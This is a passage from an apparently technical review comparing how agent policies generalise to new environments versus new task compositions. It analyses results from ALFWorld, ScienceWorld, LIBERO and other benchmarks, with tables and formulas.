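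gSCAN also provided early evidence on modular design. Ruis and Lake (2022), in *Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation*, added as many as 150 extra adverbs to the original four, and an undivided network still didn't generalise. A network with separate modules for perception, navigation, interaction and the transformation of action sequences could use the extra data. *Improved Compositional Generalization by Generating Demonstrations for Meta-Learning* (2023) notes that it did well on the two adverb tests but was level with the baseline or only slightly better elsewhere. Ruis and Lake themselves found that the added data had to resemble the kind of combination in the test.

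### How a richer environment helped

gSCAN shows its agent the whole grid from above, as a table of symbols. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, had already found that such details affect composition. Their agent learned by reinforcement to lift ten objects and to put three of them on a bed. It then had to put the other seven on the bed, a new pairing of action and object.

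In a grid world seen from above, the agent succeeded 40% of the time. Success rose to 60% when the view was a smaller window that moved with the agent, and to 63% in a 3D room with a first-person view. Training accuracy was at least 93% in all three. The instructions had the same structure throughout, so the difference came from what the agent saw and did. Hill and colleagues suggest that a view centred on the agent makes it easier to divide experience into reusable pieces. With a larger set of objects, the agent in the 3D room succeeded over 90% of the time.

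A second experiment compared two systems with the same network, an agent that could walk around and a classifier that saw a single image. Both had to pick out objects by new combinations of colour and shape. The agent got 100% right and the classifier 80%, perhaps because moving around provides many views of each object.

The agent also generalised better after training on more varied instructions. Hill and colleagues taught it to find something that is "not" a given object. After training on six such objects, it got 40% right on new ones, worse than guessing between the two objects in the room. After training on 100, it got 78%. These are small simulations with simple physics, where lifting a pencil and lifting a toy helicopter take much the same movements. A real gripper might need a different grasp for each.

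### Later results

Several methods have now solved SCAN's hardest tests. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) brought a transformer's error on the "jump" test below 1%, mainly by reassigning the meanings of words throughout training, so that the network had to practise using words it had only just learned. They also taught 25 people a small invented language. These people gave the rule-based answer 80.7% of the time, so perfect systematicity is a stricter standard than human performance.

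*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) instead uses examples in the prompt to show a language model how to split a long command into short ones. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) gives the accuracy of least-to-most prompting on SCAN as 99.7%, against 16% for prompts that only ask for step-by-step reasoning. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports 99.6% for a system given a specification of the grammar. In both cases the system applied a method for splitting commands that people had supplied, and a household robot seldom gets that much help.

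Language models can still lose accuracy as tasks combine more familiar parts. *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) describes web tasks assembled from ten basic modules, with 100 tasks for each size. As the number of modules rose from three to eight, success fell from 85% to 19% for Qwen3-8B and from 97% to 46% for GPT-4o-mini, both small models that are no longer recent. The extra chances to fail in a longer task explain only part of this drop. If each module had its own fixed and independent chance of success, we would expect about 65% and 92% at eight modules, based on the three-module scores. Combining the modules must itself add difficulty, perhaps because the pages become crowded.

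Zhang and colleagues reduce this difficulty by changing what the model sees. They use a harness, a program that controls the text in each call to a language model. The harness stores a long input and lets the model write code that passes short pieces of it to further calls, so each call looks familiar even if the whole task is new. After reinforcement learning on short tasks, the system's scores on tasks 2 to 64 times longer stayed close to its training scores, while the model without the harness improved less.

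### Environments made of familiar parts

An environment can also be a new composition, such as the first kitchen to have both a high counter and dim light. *BabyAI++* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tests this in a grid world with coloured floor tiles. A tile may be slippery, sticky (it holds the agent for a few moves) or a trap (it ends the episode). In the training version of one level, blue tiles are either traps or sticky, and green tiles are either slippery or sticky. The test allows every pairing of colour and effect, and a short text lists the pairings that apply.

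Most of the policies still did well in the test. On that level, a policy that saw only the grid went from 95.8% success in training to 93.7% in the test, and the best of three policies that also read the text went from 97.5% to 94.2%. FiLM, a network that uses the text to rescale its visual features, had the clearest drop, from 98.6% to 85.5%. Cao and colleagues suspect that it had memorised whole sentences. On a harder level, three of the four policies scored higher in the test than in training.

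This is weak evidence that recombined environments are easy. The test mixes new pairings with trained ones, which makes any drop in performance on the new ones look smaller. The policy without the text had no description of what a colour meant in a given episode but still nearly always reached its goal, so the level hardly requires that knowledge. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not make understanding the text necessary for success.

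The design is still useful, because it shows that the contrast between new environments and new compositions mixes two distinctions. One is whether the environment or the task changed, and the other is whether the parts were familiar:

| | Every part familiar | Some part new |
|---|---|---|
| Environment changes | A slippery blue floor, after slippery green floors and blue traps | A sticky floor, when no training floor was sticky |
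| Task changes | Put two mugs on the shelf, after putting one there | Slice an apple, when no training task involved slicing |

A policy that has never encountered a sticky floor or used a knife needs training that includes the missing part. If its training already included every part, more varied combinations may be enough. For example, training on 32 combined commands raised accuracy on "jump" from about 1% to 88%.

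## When the two diverge, and by how much in language-model agents

The networks in the gSCAN experiments handled almost any new arrangement of objects but failed on several new combinations of familiar words. Language-model agents might do better, since their pretraining includes a great deal of text about kitchens before they learn to act in one. In ALFWorld, their scores still fall much further on new task types than in new rooms, although other benchmarks seem to show the opposite. The interpretation of these results depends on the sense of "diverge" and on whether the two tests were equally hard to begin with.

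### Four meanings of "diverge"

Let $S_E$ be a policy's success rate under environment shift and $S_T$ its success rate under task shift. A claim that the two kinds of generalisation diverge can mean any of these:

- The scores differ, so $S_E - S_T$ is not zero.
- The gaps differ. The policy loses more on one test than on the other, compared with a policy whose training included the test condition.
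- The gains are uneven. A change to the policy, such as a new reward, moves one score more than the other.
- The correlation is weak. Across many policies, a high $S_E$ says little about $S_T$.

The two scores can differ and still be perfectly correlated. If every policy scores exactly 30 points lower on new task types than in new rooms, any change to a policy moves both scores equally.

The usual generalisation gap is the score on training conditions, $S_0$, minus the score in new environments, $S_E$, or on new task combinations, $S_T$. If both tests use the same $S_0$, the difference between the gaps is $(S_0 - S_T) - (S_0 - S_E) = S_E - S_T$, which is just the difference in test scores. Comparing gaps adds information only if each test has its own baseline, $B_E$ or $B_T$, which is the score of a policy also trained on the test condition. The gaps are then $B_E - S_E$ and $B_T - S_T$.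 Suppose a policy scores 85% in new kitchens and 60% on two-mug chores. If training in those kitchens would have given 88%, and training on two-mug chores only 65%, the gaps are 3 and 5 points. In that case, 23 points of the 25-point difference in scores come from two-mug chores being harder.

To measure uneven gains, a researcher needs both scores before and after the change. Here is an invented example:

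| | New rooms | New task types |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 70% | 40% |
| After the change | 85% | 43% |
| Gain in points | 15 | 3 |

The difference of differences is

$$D = (S_E^{\text{after}} - S_E^{\text{before}}) - (S_T^{\text{after}} - S_T^{\text{before}}) = 15 - 3 = 12.$$

If new task types are always 20 points harder, those 20 points cancel, because the formula only compares scores on the same test. But $D$ is noisier because it combines the errors of four scores. With 128 separate games per score, the standard error of $D$ is about 8 points, so a $D$ of 12 is compatible with no real difference. Halving the error would take about 510 games per score.

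For the correlation, a researcher needs both scores for each of several policies, numbered $k$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_k (S_{E,k} - \bar S_E)(S_{T,k} - \bar S_T)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (S_{E,k} - \bar S_E)^2 \, \sum_k (S_{T,k} - \bar S_T)^2}}.$$

An $r$ near 1 means the policies that do best in new rooms also do best on new task types. If $r$ is near 0, knowing how policies rank on one test doesn't help predict how they rank on the other.

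### What can fake a divergence

The most obvious problem is that held-out tasks may be harder or longer. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* reports an agent's scores by task type in ALFWorld's new rooms. The agent succeeded in every game of five types and in 82.4% of the Pick Two & Place games. Those games averaged 26.6 steps, compared with 10.6 to 17.1 for the other types. All six types were familiar, so a researcher who held out Pick Two would see a shortfall of about 18 points even if leaving it out of training did no harm.

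Scores near zero or near the ceiling can also make comparisons misleading. An agent that already succeeds in every game can't score higher, so a better method would seem to help only on the harder test. In experiments by Ferraz and colleagues, a fine-tuned Gemma 3-4B model succeeded on 1.6% of games of held-out types. A score that low can hide differences between policies, because an agent that gets four steps right and misses the fifth scores the same as one that never moves.

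Experiments also hold out few task types. ALFWorld has six, so there are only 15 ways to hold out two of them, and most experiments try just one of these pairs. Running more games makes the score for that pair more precise, but it doesn't show how the policy would do on a different pair.

The last problem, specific to pretrained models, is that a held-out task is new only to the final stage of training, and the model may have read about it before. Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, quote a score of 58.7% on Pick Two for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no training in ALFWorld. Testing the model both before and after training, and measuring the gain on each test, partly solves the problem.

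### New rooms and held-out types in ALFWorld

*RLVMR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test with three levels of difficulty. At the first two levels, the agent trains on all six ALFWorld task types and is then tested in the rooms it trained in (level one) or in new rooms (level two). At the third, it trains on four task types and is tested on the other two.

The methods they compared build on GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. GRPO has the agent attempt the same task several times and scores each attempt against the others:

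$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training then makes the actions in attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets an $A_i$ of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Every action in an attempt gets that attempt's score, even if the action was useless. GiGPO also gives credit to individual steps. RLVMR has the agent tag its steps as planning, exploration or reflection, and simple rules give extra reward when a tagged step contributes to solving the task.

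Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, ran the same test with a method called DERL. Its reward combines four numbers: whether the task succeeded, and the average step score in the first, middle and last third of the attempt. A small language model writes formulas that combine them, each formula trains a policy, and formulas whose policies do well become more likely. One version keeps a single formula throughout training, while the other switches to a new one in each round. All the policies in the table started from the same language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the scores are success rates in per cent:

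| Method in ALFWorld | Trained rooms | New rooms | Held-out types |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, reward for success only | 76.6 | 71.1 | 29.7 |
| GRPO, average of the four numbers | 88.1 | 85.4 | 30.5 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 83.2 | 48.0 |
| RLVMR | 89.1 | 87.9 | 56.3 |
| DERL, one formula | 91.0 | 89.1 | 65.0 |
| DERL, new formula each round | 91.8 | 88.3 | 76.4 |

In ALFWorld, scores fall much more on held-out task types than in new rooms. GiGPO loses 3.5 points in new rooms and another 35.2 on held-out types, and RLVMR loses 1.2 and another 31.6. The second step also changes the policy, because the held-out types are played by a separate agent trained on four types instead of six. That agent plays only in new rooms, so the test has no scores for held-out types in trained rooms. The fairest comparison is between the new-room and held-out scores, since the rooms are new in both.

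Difficulty explains only part of that drop. Dupty and colleagues quote scores for GiGPO trained on all six types, and the two lowest are Examine in Light at 67.5% and Pick Two at 76.4%, an average of 72%. Even if these had been the two held-out types, their difficulty would explain only about 11 of the 35 points. Dupty and colleagues also retrained GiGPO and tested it in new rooms, where its two weakest types, Heat and Clean, averaged 76%, also well above 48%. Some of the remaining drop could come from having fewer types to train on.

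The loss from new rooms is much smaller, and often too small to measure well. In the rerun by Dupty and colleagues, GiGPO fell from 89.1% in trained rooms to 82.8% in new ones. Each score comes from 128 games and a single trained policy, so the 6.3-point drop has a standard error of more than 4 points. Their own agent, which is penalised slightly for each step that reveals nothing new, went from 95.3% to 94.5%. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) reports another training method that beats GRPO by 23.7 points in trained rooms and by 29.2 in new ones, with overlapping margins of error. Neither result includes held-out task types, so they show only that the gains from better training can carry over fully to new rooms.

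ScienceWorld doesn't repeat the pattern. The same six methods had these success rates there:

| Method in ScienceWorld | Seen | Unseen | Held-out types |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, reward for success only | 21.1 | 13.7 | 10.9 |
| GRPO, average of the four numbers | 37.9 | 31.3 | 18.0 |
| GiGPO | 25.8 | 15.2 | 4.7 |
| RLVMR | 46.9 | 34.4 | 26.5 |
| DERL, one formula | 47.7 | 43.0 | 30.1 |
| DERL, new formula each round | 98.2 | 95.3 | 31.3 |

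In ScienceWorld, GiGPO drops 10.6 points from the seen to the unseen split and then 10.5 on held-out task types. RLVMR drops 12.5 and then 7.9, so its larger drop comes first. The comparison with ALFWorld is weaker because ScienceWorld's unseen split changes the substance or object in the instruction, so it is not a pure environment shift. It is also weaker because GiGPO ends at 4.7%, so its second drop could not have been much larger.

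In ALFWorld, RLVMR's success rate is 4.7 points higher than GiGPO's in new rooms and 8.3 points higher on held-out task types. However, GiGPO failed in only 16.8% of games in new rooms, so there was much less left to improve there. RLVMR removes 28% of GiGPO's failures in new rooms, compared with 16% on held-out types. Since the larger gain depends on which measure is used, we can't tell from these scores which kind of generalisation RLVMR helps more.

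Other pairs of rows show the divergence more clearly. Rewarding the average of the four numbers instead of success alone raises GRPO's score in new rooms by 14.3 points and its score on held-out types by 0.8. The gap between these gains is 13.5 points, with a standard error of about 2.3 based on the spread over four training runs. A ceiling can't explain the gap, because the score on held-out types was at 30%. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the averaged reward fits the training tasks without transferring to new ones.

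Changing DERL's formula each round has the reverse effect in ALFWorld, raising the score on held-out types by 11.4 points and lowering the score in new rooms by 0.8 points. In ScienceWorld, the same change raises the unseen score from 43.0% to 95.3% but the held-out score only from 30.1% to 31.3%. The unseen score alone would suggest that the policy had almost mastered the benchmark. A change to training can therefore improve either kind of generalisation while leaving the other almost unchanged, though each of these comparisons uses only one choice of held-out types.

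The evidence for a weak correlation is much poorer. Across the six methods, the correlation between the unseen and held-out scores is 0.71 in ALFWorld and 0.77 in ScienceWorld. With only six methods, the 95% interval for the ALFWorld figure runs from about −0.2 to 0.97, which allows for anything from no relation to an almost perfect one. The methods are also not independent, since they all use the same base model and are trained in closely related ways.

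Model size also matters. Zhang and colleagues report that RLVMR scores 83.6% on the hardest level with a 7-billion-parameter model, 27 points more than with the small one. The larger model may generalise better from the four types it was trained on, or it may already have known more about the held-out chores.

### The same policy on trained and held-out types

The held-out level of that test uses a separately trained policy, so it can't show how much a single policy's performance drops when the task type changes. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* tests one policy on both the task types it trained on and the ones held out. The policy is a 4-billion-parameter language model trained on every type except Cool & Place and Pick Two & Place.

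Its method, LaMer, uses meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to learn from its own attempts. The agent gets up to three tries at the same game. After each failure it writes a short reflection, which stays in its prompt for the next try. Training gives early actions credit for later success. If $g_t^{(n)}$ is the return from step $t$ of attempt $n$, the quantity to maximise is

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m > n} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}.$$

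With $\gamma_{\text{traj}} = 0.6$, the value used in most of the experiments, an action in the first attempt is credited with 36% of the return from the third. An agent can therefore earn reward by using its first attempt to find out where things are. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action is credited only with return from its own attempt. Both methods used 24 attempts per task for each training update.

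| | Pick | Examine | Clean | Heat | Cool (held out) | Pick Two (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 91.9 | 52.9 | 48.4 | 44.8 | 42.8 | 21.2 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 95.5 | 83.0 | 67.9 | 86.6 | 58.1 | 36.0 |
| LaMer | 97.7 | 100.0 | 90.2 | 89.5 | 81.0 | 50.2 |

After ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent averages 83% on the trained task types and 47% on the held-out ones, Cool and Pick Two. Only about 9 points of this 36-point difference appeared during training. The untrained model already scored 59.5% and 32% on the same two groups, a difference of 27.5 points. That earlier difference can't be a failure to generalise from the trained types, because the model had not yet been trained on any of the six.

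Measured by gains over the untrained model, both methods also help more on the task types they trained on, and a larger share of LaMer's gain carries over to held-out types. Ordinary reinforcement learning added 24 points on the trained types and 15 on the held-out ones, while LaMer added 35 and 34. These averages understate the gap between trained and held-out types, because the untrained model already succeeded in 92% of games of Pick, one of the trained types, and had little room to improve there. Without Pick, ordinary reinforcement learning gained 30.5 points on trained types and 15 on held-out types, and LaMer gained 44.5 and 34.

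LaMer's advantage may also come partly from learning during the test. When an agent fails at a two-object task and writes down why, its next attempt is not entirely zero-shot. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, LaMer succeeded in 67.8% of tasks at the first attempt and 89.1% within three attempts. The best ordinary method succeeded in 73.4% at the first attempt, but only 75.2% within three.

Of the two held-out task types, Pick Two is a new composition, since every step in it occurs in Pick & Place. Cool & Place is a new primitive because it needs a step that none of the four trained types includes. Ordinary reinforcement learning added about 15 points to each. Every row in the table has a higher score for Cool & Place, although one would expect a new primitive to be harder. The likely reason is pretraining. A language model can learn from its pretraining text that fridges make things cold,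 so a step missing from the ALFWorld training tasks isn't necessarily new to it.

Ferraz and colleagues allow a tighter check on difficulty. They fine-tuned models on demonstrations of the easy task types and tested them on games of the easy and the hard types, using ALFWorld's new rooms for both. The hard set has 61 games, which matches the combined number of Heat, Cool and Pick Two games in that split, so these appear to be the held-out types. Plain fine-tuning gave the following success rates:

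| Model | Easy types (trained) | Hard types (held out) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3-8B | 98.6 | 34.4 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 61.6 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 86.3 | 21.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B-1M | 98.6 | 23.0 |

The results for Qwen 2.5-7B put limits on both gaps. When fine-tuned on all the types, the model scored 94.1% over the 134 games of the split, so it failed in about eight. Even if all eight were hard games, it would have succeeded in 53 of the 61, or 87%. That is the lowest possible value of the baseline $B_T$, so leaving the hard types out of training lowered success on them by at least 65 points. The gap for new rooms can't be more than about 14 points, because the policy trained on easy types scored 86.3% on those types in the new rooms and no baseline can exceed 100%. The two gaps therefore differ by at least 50 points, however hard the held-out games are.

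Pretraining doesn't remove the contrast here. Before fine-tuning, Ministral succeeded in 8% of the easy games and none of the hard ones. Training on the easy types raised success on the hard ones by 34 points, but it raised success in new rooms far more.

Ferraz and colleagues then tried to close the gap with retrieval. Before each game, the system looks up two recorded attempts at similar tasks and adds them to the prompt. For Qwen 2.5-7B, doing this only at test time raised the score on hard types from 21.3% to 70.5%. Training the model with such examples in its prompt from the start raised it to 90.2%, while the score on easy types stayed at about 85%. However, the recorded attempts come from the held-out task types themselves, so the test is few-shot and doesn't show that the model can work out a new kind of chore unaided.

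### Easier transfer to new tasks than to new benchmarks

Xi and colleagues seem to find the opposite order. They split the tasks in each of their five benchmarks into easy and hard by how often an untrained Qwen2.5-7B model succeeded. After reinforcement learning on the easy WebShop tasks, that model's score on the hard ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%. In ALFWorld, it rose from 21.4% to 89.7%, and a 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 8.0% to 82.0%. The larger model gained much less on SearchQA, a benchmark of factual questions, where its score rose from 10.4% to 21.1%.

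Transfer to other benchmarks was weak. Xi and colleagues trained each of the two models on one benchmark at a time and tested each of the ten resulting policies on the other four benchmarks. The average change from the untrained model ranged from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 6.7, while scores on the training benchmark rose by 15 to 79 points. Some individual scores changed much more than these averages, in both directions. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 28.6% on WebShop before training, 47.1% after training on SearchQA, and 10.3% after training on BabyAI, a grid world.

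Neither half of the experiment matches the definitions in the environment-task grid, so the results don't show that new tasks are easy and new environments hard. A hard task here is one that an untrained model often fails, and it can be of the same type as an easy one, with the mug in the last cupboard instead of the first. The large gains therefore don't conflict with the low scores on held-out task types in Ferraz and colleagues' experiments.

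Switching the "environment" from BabyAI to ALFWorld changes too much at once, because it replaces the rooms, the goals, the commands and the form of the observations. BabyAI gives the agent a list of valid actions at every step and ALFWorld, in this setup, does not, so a policy that learned to choose from a list has had no practice at producing commands itself. A new room within ALFWorld, by contrast, leaves every command unchanged. Xi and colleagues therefore measure transfer to a new interface and a new set of tasks together.

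Of the four meanings, only uneven gains applies here, and it applies to a different pair of tests, namely harder tasks within a benchmark and tasks from another benchmark. Subtracting the untrained scores removes much of the effect of what the models knew from pretraining, but it doesn't equalise the room for improvement, since the hard tasks are by construction those on which the untrained model scored low.

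Earlier research on web agents found a similar order. Mind2Web (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 2,000 tasks on 137 real websites, with three test splits. The cross-task split has new instructions for websites that appear in training. The cross-website split has new websites from familiar domains, such as another airline. The cross-domain split has websites from domains that do not appear in training. The largest fine-tuned model got about 52% of individual steps right on the cross-task split, 39% on new websites and 40% in new domains, so accuracy was 13 points lower on new websites and fell no further when the domain was also new.

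This is closer to a real comparison of environments and tasks, but it is still uneven. A new instruction on a familiar airline site may change only the cities and the date, not the type of task, while a new website brings new menus and often a new order of steps. The scores also count single steps. The model completed about 5% or less of whole tasks on all three splits, too few to show a difference.

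Training an agent on one benchmark can also make it worse on others, which Liu and colleagues call a "generalization tax". They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one benchmark at a time and averaged the results over three runs. Training on ALFWorld raised the model's success rate there by 47 percentage points but lowered its WebShop score from 34.4% to 15.2%. Its score on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, rose only from 12.5% to 14.0%.

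Part of the tax is forgetting. The model in this experiment could hardly use WebShop at first, so Liu and colleagues gave it 20 steps of reinforcement learning there before the main training began. WebShop was therefore not unseen, and the fall to 15.2% includes the loss of something the model had learned. A second version of the model started with demonstrations from ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. When it then trained on Sokoban, its WebShop score fell only from 38.3% to 34.0%, compared with a fall from 34.4% to 15.0% for the first version. The second version did worse on Sokoban, which was not among the demonstrations. Its Sokoban score fell from 14.1% to 9.0% after training on WebShop, while the first version's stayed at about 12.5%. A policy's score on an "unseen" benchmark can thus depend on what it saw earlier in training.

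Liu and colleagues also found a change that affects other benchmarks much more than the training one. In half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant text to what the agent reads, for instance that the wall is blue. With this text, the first version gained 47.7 points on ALFWorld instead of 47.2, but its WebShop score after training was 23.8% instead of 15.2%. Its Sokoban score was slightly lower, at 11.2% instead of 14.0%. The agent's ALFWorld score was still below 75%, so a ceiling there does not explain the uneven gains. The WebShop score was still well under the 34.4% the model had before it trained on ALFWorld, so the extra text reduced the damage without producing positive transfer to WebShop.

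## Why success in new environments need not carry over to new compositions

Language-model agents in ALFWorld lose little in new rooms and a great deal on held-out task types. That could be a quirk of one benchmark, but there is a general argument for expecting it:

1. To finish a chore, a policy has to choose the right sequence of steps, carry out each step in the room it is in, and begin each step from whatever state the previous one left.
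2. A new environment mainly makes the individual steps harder.
3. A new composition mainly makes the choice of sequence and the hand-offs harder.
4. Training that improves one of these abilities can therefore leave the others weak.

A new kitchen can make the mug harder to find and grip for a policy trained on the one-mug chore, but the order of steps stays the same. The two-mug chore in a familiar kitchen changes that order and requires the policy to put the second mug on a shelf that already holds one.

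The first premise is close to a definition. The second and third are empirical claims because they include the word "mainly", and the argument could fail if either is false.

### Success as a product

Let $q$ be the probability that the policy chooses the right sequence. Let $s_i$ be the probability that it completes step $i$ from a suitable starting state, and $h_i$ the probability that step $i$ leaves a state from which the next step can begin. For a chore with $n$ steps,

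$$P(\text{success}) = q \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} s_i \times \prod_{i=1}^{n-1} h_i.$$

ALFRED's Pick & Place has four subgoals, and doing it twice takes eight. If the policy always chooses the right sequence ($q = 1$), the formula gives:

| Chore | Calculation | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Four steps at 0.9, familiar room | $0.9^4$ | 0.66 |
| Four steps at 0.8, new room | $0.8^4$ | 0.41 |
| Eight steps at 0.9, familiar room, perfect hand-offs | $0.9^8$ | 0.43 |
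| Eight steps at 0.9, familiar room, hand-offs at 0.9 | $0.9^8 \times 0.9^7$ | 0.21 |

Success falls in the third row only because the chore is longer, not because of any failure of composition. The added length lowers success about as much as moving the shorter chore to a new room does. The right baseline for the two-mug chore is therefore 0.43, and only the fall from 0.43 to 0.21 counts as a failure of composition.

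Length has a large effect in practice too. In *RoboCasa365*, Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies on 300 simulated kitchen tasks and tested them in the training kitchens. The best policy, GR00T N1.5, succeeded 43% of the time on single-skill tasks, 9.6% on multi-step tasks from its training set and 4.4% on new multi-step tasks. If each step succeeded independently 43% of the time, a two-step task would succeed 18% of the time and a three-step task 8%, so length could explain most of the first drop. Only the second drop, from 9.6% to 4.4%, might come from new combinations, and it is hard to measure at such low scores. Newer policies are much better at single skills. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports an average success rate of 78.1% on them, but its multi-step scores still vary widely, with 6% for packing identical lunches and 90% for scrubbing a cutting board.

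Because overall success is a product, the same improvement can raise two scores by different amounts. Suppose training in more rooms raises the success rate of each step in new rooms from 0.8 to 0.9. Success on a familiar four-step chore then rises from 0.41 to 0.66. On a new four-step chore for which the policy finds the right sequence only a tenth of the time, success rises from 0.04 to 0.07, even with perfect hand-offs. Both scores grow by a factor of 1.6 because the steps improve equally in both. The gain in points is only a tenth as large on the new chore because the policy usually chooses the wrong sequence.

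### When the steps are not independent

Multiplying success rates measured separately assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. This assumption can fail because some rooms are hard for every step. Suppose each step always works in half of the rooms and works 80% of the time in the other half. Each step then succeeds 90% of the time on average, but four steps all succeed 70% of the time, not the 66% that multiplying gives, and eight all succeed 58% of the time, not 43%. Retrying also makes the product of the single-try rates too low. If an agent notices a failed step and gets one more independent try, a 90% success rate per step becomes 99%, and eight steps all succeed 92% of the time.

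Earlier steps can also make later ones harder, which pushes the true figure below the product. *BOSS* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured this for a simulated robot arm, using ten chains of three skills and four learning methods. Most chains did much worse than the product of the success rates of the three skills tested separately. The paper calls this product an "upper bound", which is too strong, since a mixture of easy and hard rooms can push a chain's success rate above it. But the result shows that the arm's own earlier actions can matter more than any such mixture.

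### Many rooms, few kinds of task

The argument matters more because training sets cover rooms more thoroughly than tasks. ALFRED's training data span 108 rooms but only seven task types. *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* (2022) describes the Home Assistant Benchmark as having 105 room layouts and three long tasks. Training in 108 rooms can encourage a network to learn what mugs have in common, but seven task sequences are few enough to memorise.

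RoboCasa365 also has far more training kitchens (2,500) than training tasks (300), though these counts somewhat overstate the difference in variety because the kitchens are every pairing of 50 floor plans with 50 styles. This pairing makes kitchens easier to add than tasks. One more style adds 50 kitchens, while one more task needs its own code and, in this dataset, 100 human demonstrations.

The same imbalance exists inside each demonstration. *APT* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2026) points out that a robot recording with $T$ image-action pairs usually has a single instruction, so the data contain at least $T$ times as much variety in what the robot sees and does as in its instructions.

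Training on more varied scenes makes policies more robust to how a scene looks. In *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025), the success rate at new camera angles rose from 27% to 43% as the number of training environments grew from 100 to 10,000. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues found that generalisation to new tasks depended on both the number and the type of training tasks, which had to call for varied solution strategies. They define a task as one instruction in one scene, so "more tasks" in their experiments can also mean more scenes.

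### Reading the task from the scene

If each training scene appears with only one task, a policy can infer the task from the scene without using the instruction. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training a robot policy that never received instructions. It succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 kitchen tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of policy with instructions.

They repeated the test on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In three of its four suites, each scene goes with one task:

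| LIBERO suite | Without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2 | 97.8 |
| Object | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| Long | 86.0 | 92.0 |
| Goal (several tasks per scene) | 9.8 | 97.4 |

Lian and colleagues explain the pattern with an inequality from information theory. Write $v$ for what the robot sees, $\ell$ for the instruction and $a$ for the action. Then

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v).$$

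The left side measures how much the action depends on the instruction once the scene is known, and the right side measures how uncertain the instruction still is at that point. If ten chores are equally likely in a kitchen, that uncertainty is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. If only one chore occurs there, the uncertainty is zero, and the policy can fit the demonstrations without using the instruction.

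The 97.4% score on the Goal suite is encouraging because it shows that the same design uses instructions when the training scenes don't determine the task. The high scores on the other three suites provide almost no evidence of whether a policy follows instructions.

Policies that do receive instructions can still ignore them. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six vision-language-action models, which are robot policies built on models pretrained on images and text. The researchers kept a familiar scene but asked for a different object in it. Three of the six, including SmolVLA, went where the scene's original task would have taken them. In the product, $q$ was close to zero for these three, though the scene had not changed.

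Training data alone do not determine whether a policy succeeds in a new composition. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained several models on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera position, and then swapped the positions. In terms of the environment-task grid, the swap put a familiar task in a familiar environment, but in a new pairing. Some models did the task that had gone with the camera position in training, while SmolVLA never did. Replacing SmolVLA's pretrained vision-and-language part with another made it susceptible to this error. SmolVLA's contrasting results in the two experiments suggest that a policy can resist one visual cue and still depend on another.

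A policy that infers its task from the scene can also do worse in new environments, because the familiar cues may be missing. Lian and colleagues' policy without instructions fitted its training recordings almost as well as the full policy did, but scored near 0% in a simulator that looked different. This mechanism therefore fits the third premise only in part.

### Instructions that trigger a memorised movement

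The other three models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment did respond to the new instruction. But when it named another object in the scene, they usually moved to where that object had stood in its own training scenes, even though it was now somewhere else. The instruction triggered a memorised movement. A policy like this can look competent on every trained task yet have no memorised movement for a new one.

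One of the three, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, appeared to locate the object correctly and still reach for the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues traced two routes by which an instruction affects its actions. One passes through the image, where the object's name directs attention to the object. The other runs directly from the instruction to the action. They moved the requested object and blocked each route in turn:

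| π0.5 | Times it reached the object, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Object moved, both routes open | 29 |
| Object moved, image route blocked | 0 |
| Object moved, direct route blocked | 64 |
| Object in its training place, direct route blocked | 199 |

When an object has been moved, the direct route pulls the arm towards the old location because it relies on memorised movements. The problem doesn't show in familiar scenes, where both routes lead to the same place. Moving an object is a change of environment, so memorised movements harm performance in new environments as well as on new compositions.

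LIBERO-PRO, a modified version of LIBERO, allows a more direct comparison. One of its changes swaps the positions of objects and keeps the instruction. Another keeps the scene and asks for a different object. Xu and colleagues report these success rates in per cent:

| Policy and change | Spatial | Object | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, objects moved | 20 | 17 | 38 |
| π0.5, different object requested | 1 | 1 | 0 |
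| LangForce, objects moved | 11 | 10 | 4 |
| LangForce, different object requested | 48 | 10 | 11 |
| APT, objects moved | 62 | 24 | 10 |
| APT, different object requested | 62 | 17 | 20 |

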